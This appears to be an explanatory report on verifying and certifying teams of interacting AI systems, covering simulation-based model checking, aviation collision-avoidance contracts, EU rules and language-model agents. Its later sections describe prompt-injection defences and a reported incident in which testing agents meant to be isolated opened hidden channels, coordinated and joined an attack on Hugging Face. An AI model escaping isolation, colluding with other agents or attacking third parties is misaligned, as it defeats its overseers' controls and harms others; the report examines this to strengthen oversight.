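Simulation needs a rule for every choice. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tools pick uniformly at random when a model leaves a choice open. At the crossing, this would give a collision probability of 1/3, when the true maximum is 1.

D'Argenio and colleagues instead sample many policies and simulate each one. Their tool represents each policy as a single 32-bit number. In each state, it hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to select an action. A policy therefore gives the same action in a given state in every run, although the tool never stores it as a table.

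The worst policy found gives a lower limit on the maximum failure probability. Sampling cannot give an upper limit in finite time, because it may have missed a worse policy. Suppose a failure requires one particular choice out of two in each of 20 states. Only about one policy in a million makes all 20 of those choices, so a sample of 1,000 policies has about a 0.1% chance of including one.

| | Exact checking | Simulation |
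|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The probability in the model, up to numerical error | An estimate or limit with a stated chance of being wrong |
| Very rare failures | No harder than common ones | About 3/p clean runs, unless a rare-event method works |
| Open choices | The worst case over all policies | The worst case among the policies sampled |
| Main limit on scale | The number of joint states and transitions | The number of runs and the time per run |

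### Is simulation enough?

The case for simulation is that no other method can handle realistic teams. D'Argenio and colleagues note that it easily handles models with billions of states. The racing study simulated up to eight drones with continuous motion, which is far more than the exact methods described so far can handle. Simulation also gave the strongest evidence about the communicating drones that Farooq and Iqbal studied. Marzari and Marchesini go further and argue that exact worst-case verification is the wrong goal for networks with memory, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how often violations occur.

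The argument against relying on simulation is that a small failure probability can still mean many failures. A fleet that completed 299 simulated runs without a failure and then carried out 10,000 missions a day could have up to 100 failures a day without contradicting the test result. After 3 million runs without a failure, the limit would be about one failure every 100 days, which may be acceptable for warehouse robots but not for aircraft.

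Running more simulations helps much less if another agent is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a drone can receive 128 different messages and steers into its neighbour after one particular sequence of ten. If the simulated messages are random, the chance that ten in a row match that sequence is 1/128¹⁰, or about 10⁻²¹, so the estimated risk would be practically zero, even though an attacker who knew the sequence could cause a collision every time.

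## What could a certificate for interacting AI systems claim?

A certificate for interacting AI systems could claim that a particular team, in a particular setting, fails with at most a stated probability. It could not claim that a policy is safe with any partner, because a policy that is harmless beside one partner can be dangerous beside another. The issuer therefore has to spell out six things. The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal shows what the entries might look like:

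| What the issuer names | Entry for the five drones |
|---|---|
| Environment model | A 20 × 20 grid where every move succeeds, random starting cells, 200 steps |
| Property and threshold | Two drones occupy the same cell in at most 1% of episodes |
| Policy versions | Five decision trees, distilled from five networks |
| Number and kinds of partners | The four other drones in the team |
| Permitted channels | One of 128 messages per step, to every drone within a distance of eight |
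| Proof, bound or estimate | An estimate of 0.3% |

Each entry limits what the result covers. A collision here means two drones in the same cell, so the definition excludes drones that would meet while swapping cells in one step. The model's starts are random, so a fleet that always takes off from one corner would start in situations that are rare in the model. The entry for policy versions lists only the trees, so the result doesn't cover the networks they copy.

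The last entry is easy to get wrong because one argument can mix proofs and estimates. The drone study applies a proved union bound to estimated pair probabilities, so its total is an estimate. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that their allowance for the trees' copying errors is conservative, and leaving it out lowers the computed collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%. Mixed arguments are likely to be common for learned agents. In the main table of the survey by Marzari and colleagues, only three methods cover whole runs, and two of those give only probabilistic guarantees.

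A policy that keeps learning has no fixed version for a certificate to name. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the US aviation regulator distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile.

### Teams of four and one new version

Suppose a warehouse runs robots in teams of four, and five software versions are in use. Several robots may run the same version and their order doesn't matter, so there are

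C(5 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(8, 4) = 70

possible teams. A sixth version adds every team that includes it. One place goes to the new version and any of the six versions can fill the other three, which gives C(8, 3) = 56 more teams. If the new version replaces an old one, there are still 35 new teams to check. If the four robots have different roles, order matters, and the figures rise to 5⁴ = 625 teams and 671 more for the sixth version.

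The check of the four-machine factory described earlier took about 2 hours 20 minutes. At that speed, checking 70 teams would take nearly a week, and each added version would take another five and a half days, provided that every check was feasible.

Leaving combinations unchecked because they look harmless is risky. At the crossing, robots that randomise and robots that defer can form three kinds of pair, and only the mixed pair always gets both robots across safely.

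| What someone checks | With five versions | Added by a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Every team of four | 70 | 56 |
| Every pair of versions | 15 | 6 |
| Each version against a fixed contract | 5 | 1 |

The second row covers only failures between two agents, and the check on each pair has to account for the other agents. The third row depends on the contract.

### What a contract would have to fix

With contracts, a new version needs only one check, and the older ones keep their certificates. But the bounds can be far too pessimistic, as in the assume-guarantee proofs described earlier.

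The contract has to stay the same while the versions change. It has to specify which messages exist, what each one commits the sender to, and who gives way when two agents are in the same position. It also needs a time limit if the team has to finish anything. It should specify what an agent does when its partner breaks a promise, since otherwise the guarantee ends at the first breach. If the designers later change any of these terms, they may have to check every version again.

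A contract also excludes some good teams. If it requires robot 2 to wait until robot 1 is done, a fast policy that relies on subtler signals fails the check even if its actual partner responds to them correctly.

### How aviation certifies systems that meet in the air

Aviation has used such a contract for decades. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and ACAS X is its successor. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains how two equipped aircraft coordinate. The one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The other may then choose any compatible manoeuvre. Because the addresses settle which aircraft chooses first, the two can't end up deferring to each other like the robots.

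ACAS X and TCAS use the same messages, so a new ACAS X aircraft can meet an old TCAS aircraft even if nobody has certified that pair. ACAS X implements a message by adding a large penalty to every manoeuvre that would violate it.

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, sets requirements in *ED-264* (2020) for different collision-avoidance systems to work together, partly so that new equipment "does not degrade the operation" of the others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) accepts ACAS X as a fully interoperable alternative to TCAS. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, simulations indicated about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions with ACAS X. Regulators approve each manufacturer's unit against a published standard and then approve its installation on a specific type of aircraft, but they don't approve combinations of aircraft.

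Simulations suggest that the contract works. TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one of two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots follow the advice. Two independent protections that each cut the risk 8-fold would together cut it 64-fold, so coordinating with the first system barely reduces the second one's benefit.

A 2002 collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows why the condition about pilots matters. One crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advice. The messages between the two TCAS devices didn't cover the controller. Under current procedures, pilots should follow TCAS advice over a controller's instructions, and controllers should stop giving separation guidance once they know that an aircraft is responding to that advice.

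This approach would suit learned agents only if there are few dangerous choices. For vertical manoeuvres, one aircraft should go up and the other down, so a single message is enough. For turns, the right choice depends on the geometry: aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way. The ACAS X version for drones therefore needs a separate table to choose the message. A household robot and a delivery robot meeting in a stairwell would need a much longer list of dangerous choices.

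### Aviation guidance on machine learning

The newer guidance on machine learning deals mainly with one learned component at a time. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, show how strong a guarantee can be in that case. The decision tables behind ACAS X are too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them. A Safety Net combines such a network with a small lookup table:

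1. Run the network at every point of a grid that covers its inputs.
2. Wherever its answer differs from the original table, store the correct answer in the lookup table.
3. In flight, consult the lookup table first and use the network only if there is no entry.

In the best configurations, the network was right for at least 97% of the points. The lookup table corrected the rest, so the two always give the original table's answer on the grid. For simplified, open-source versions of the system, the network and lookup table together were more than ten times smaller than the original table for vertical manoeuvres and almost a thousand times smaller for horizontal ones.

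This proves only that the network is a faithful copy of the original ACAS X tables at the grid points, not that two aircraft using it will stay apart. The tables come from an MDP in which the other aircraft accelerates at random, and even a perfect copy inherits that assumption.

Extending an exhaustive check to more partners would bring back the state explosion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, require complete coverage of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A second intruder adds its own range, bearing, heading, speed and time to closest approach. With only ten values for each, the grid would have 100,000 times as many points.

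Most of the relevant texts are still drafts:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's proposed AI trustworthiness rules (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal published in November 2025 |
| ED-324, a joint European and US standard for machine learning in aircraft | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
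| Report on reinforcement learning under ED-324 | Draft, due in June 2027 |

EASA (2026) announced that the concept paper is the first in its series to address reinforcement learning and operations where no human may be present. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. The dates for ED-324 and its companion report come from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The standard has already been delayed from June 2026, the target given in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

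In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including a declared operational domain, robustness tests, control over which version is in use, and monitoring in service. These match several rows of the certificate table. EASA also suggests questions for regulators to ask an applicant, but none covers which other learned systems the product will meet. An applicant could still include other aircraft in the operational domain, and a regulator could require this.

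*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) points to the same gap in standards. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, after a three-year US project that compared ways of assuring such systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents or teams of agents. The European Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, so the rules for both apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) agrees that the framework addresses the risks in principle, but argues that features such as multi-step planning and unsupervised tool calls make some of those risks worse and need separate analysis.

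Some duties for high-risk systems do mention interaction. In the Act's 2024 text, Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires the provider to document how the system interacts with other AI systems outside it, where applicable. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements.

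A company that sells a ready-made team of agents could presumably have it assessed as one system. A team that forms after sale is a harder case, such as when one firm's purchasing agent interacts with another firm's sales agent. Each provider has to consider interaction in general, but these provisions don't require a test with that particular partner. If the partner's developer releases a new version, the first firm's product stays the same, so it isn't obvious that anyone has to repeat an assessment. All 56 new combinations in the warehouse could appear without anyone modifying an older version.

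The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, has also delayed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines to help companies and authorities decide which systems are high-risk. For aviation, the requirements come through sector rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act.

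The EU's guidance for general-purpose models comes closer to a rule about combinations of systems. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren notes that the EU's Code of Practice for these models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate. The code also calls for safety measures that include techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents. It is voluntary and treats collusion as a tendency of an individual model. How often a model colludes may depend heavily on its partners, so developers would need to name those partners when reporting the results of an evaluation.

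### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no small finite model, because its next action can depend on everything it has read. An agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of 1,000 pieces, and two such agents have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ joint histories. The model-checking results described earlier for language models required models without memory and tasks with few states.

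Researchers have therefore turned to verifying what surrounds the models. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), describe how a host agent divides a job among other agents and tools, and what stages each subtask passes through. They state roughly 30 requirements for this process in temporal logic. A model checker could use the resulting specification for protocols and workflows, which leaves the language models' decisions open.

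Work on tool permissions has produced firmer results. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect an agent from instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it reads. One model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. This design completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantee covers only where data can go and what can trigger an action, so a misleading email can still lead to a wrong summary.

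Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) instead enforces rules while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before deleting files. It prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases involving agents that run code. This is a test result, and it depends on someone having written a rule for each danger.

The permission approach also works for teams of agents. Suppose a reader agent can open a confidential file but can't send email, and a sender agent can email anyone but can't open the file. To check whether the secret can get out, an engineer can treat both language models as free to do anything their permissions allow. The system's state then only has to include whether the reader has the secret, whether the sender has it, and whether the secret has left the company, which gives at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

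Each agent is safe on its own. If the agents can't communicate, the sender never obtains the secret, so no leak is possible whatever models are running. If they can communicate, the secret can leak in three steps: the reader opens the file, the reader passes the contents to the sender, and the sender emails them out. With n agents there are up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, but the tool doesn't need to list them, because an agent that has obtained the secret can always pass it on later. The tool only has to search for a path of permitted channels from the file to the outside, which takes time proportional to the number of agents and channels.

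This check avoids the state explosion by ignoring how the agents would behave. It therefore rejects every team that has a forbidden path, including teams that would never leak anything. An approval stays valid when a model version changes, so a sixth version adds no new combinations to check. The check does not cover failures that can occur without a forbidden path.

Interacting AI systems can fail in many ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. It also identifies seven risk factors, including unequal information, network effects and security weaknesses that exist only in systems of several agents. In the dining philosophers test, copies of one language model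 reached a deadlock by taking forks they were allowed to take, so permissions would not have prevented it.

### When isolated agents were not isolated

A check of permitted channels is valid only if the list of channels is complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where the list was incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of large numbers of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

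The agents achieved things together that METR believes they could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. These figures are approximate, because a small part of the communication is missing from the data and METR relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the rest.

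The incident undermines two kinds of calculation. First, a probability measured on isolated agents can't be applied to agents that can talk to each other. If testers had found that an isolated agent joins such an attack with probability 0.1%, they would expect about one attacker among 1,200 isolated agents, but they could not infer how many to expect once the agents communicate. Second, the runs were no longer independent samples. Statistically, 1,200 agents that share plans are closer to one large run than to 1,200 small ones, so the sample sizes in the previous section would not apply.

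A certificate that listed "no communication" under permitted channels would have become void when the first message got through, even if all its calculations were correct. Nobody could have learned in advance from evidence about the models that the isolation would fail, because it depended on the infrastructure. The issuer would therefore have to test the barriers as well as the agents. OpenAI's technical report lists, among its lessons, that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

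### Proof, monitoring or staged testing

Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and limits on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives. People who favour one of these approaches, or gradual testing, disagree mainly about which to rely on most.

Proof before deployment can cover the very rare or deliberately provoked failures that simulation misses. But it depends on a model of the system, and no full model exists for language-model agents. A smaller model may rest on a false assumption, such as isolation. The best response is to prove properties of the parts that engineers control, such as permissions, shields and lookup tables, while assuming nothing about what the learned policies will do. This leaves a shorter list of assumptions, which others can test. The approach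 works for requirements that something must never happen. It does much less to show that the team gets its work done, since two robots that keep deferring to each other would meet such requirements.

Run-time monitoring avoids the explosion because a monitor needs only the current joint state, not every possible one. It can also catch behaviour that nobody modelled, if it shows up in what the monitor observes. But the monitor may act too late. The ACAS X tables include a region just before a collision where neither climbing nor descending would help, so the system advises nothing. Intervening can also cause harm, because stopping a robot halfway across the crossing leaves it in the other's way. Restricted interfaces are the usual answer to both problems. If agents can interact only at certain points and through certain messages, designers can ensure there is a safe fallback at each point.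 As the incident shows, the restriction itself needs testing, preferably by people trying to get round it.

Staged testing of whole populations has the best record in practice. After extensive simulation, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters between aircraft. Pilots then used the system in ordinary flights for nine months, which showed that the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed further changes. Collision-avoidance systems also broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, so regulators can keep looking for problems after deployment. Mid-air collisions involving passenger jets have become nearly 100 times rarer since 1970, falling to about one per 650 million flight hours, although better air traffic control and training also contributed.

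Such testing is slow, however, and a small early stage can miss a failure that is likely only among many agents. Tuning ACAS X alone took 15 months, longer than many AI models stay in use. Suppose that each agent has a 0.1% chance of opening a hidden channel, which all the others then join. A trial with ten agents has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but in a population of 1,200 the chance that it occurs is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

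Supporters of staged testing can answer that this is why the stages should grow gradually, with a rule for stopping and a way to return to the previous version. They can also test a contract over many months while the versions of the systems using it change, as aviation did with its coordination messages. But if an agent can invent new ways to communicate, the contract has to cover more than the messages its designers anticipated. A trial without incident also supports claims only about populations of the same size and mix as the one tested.
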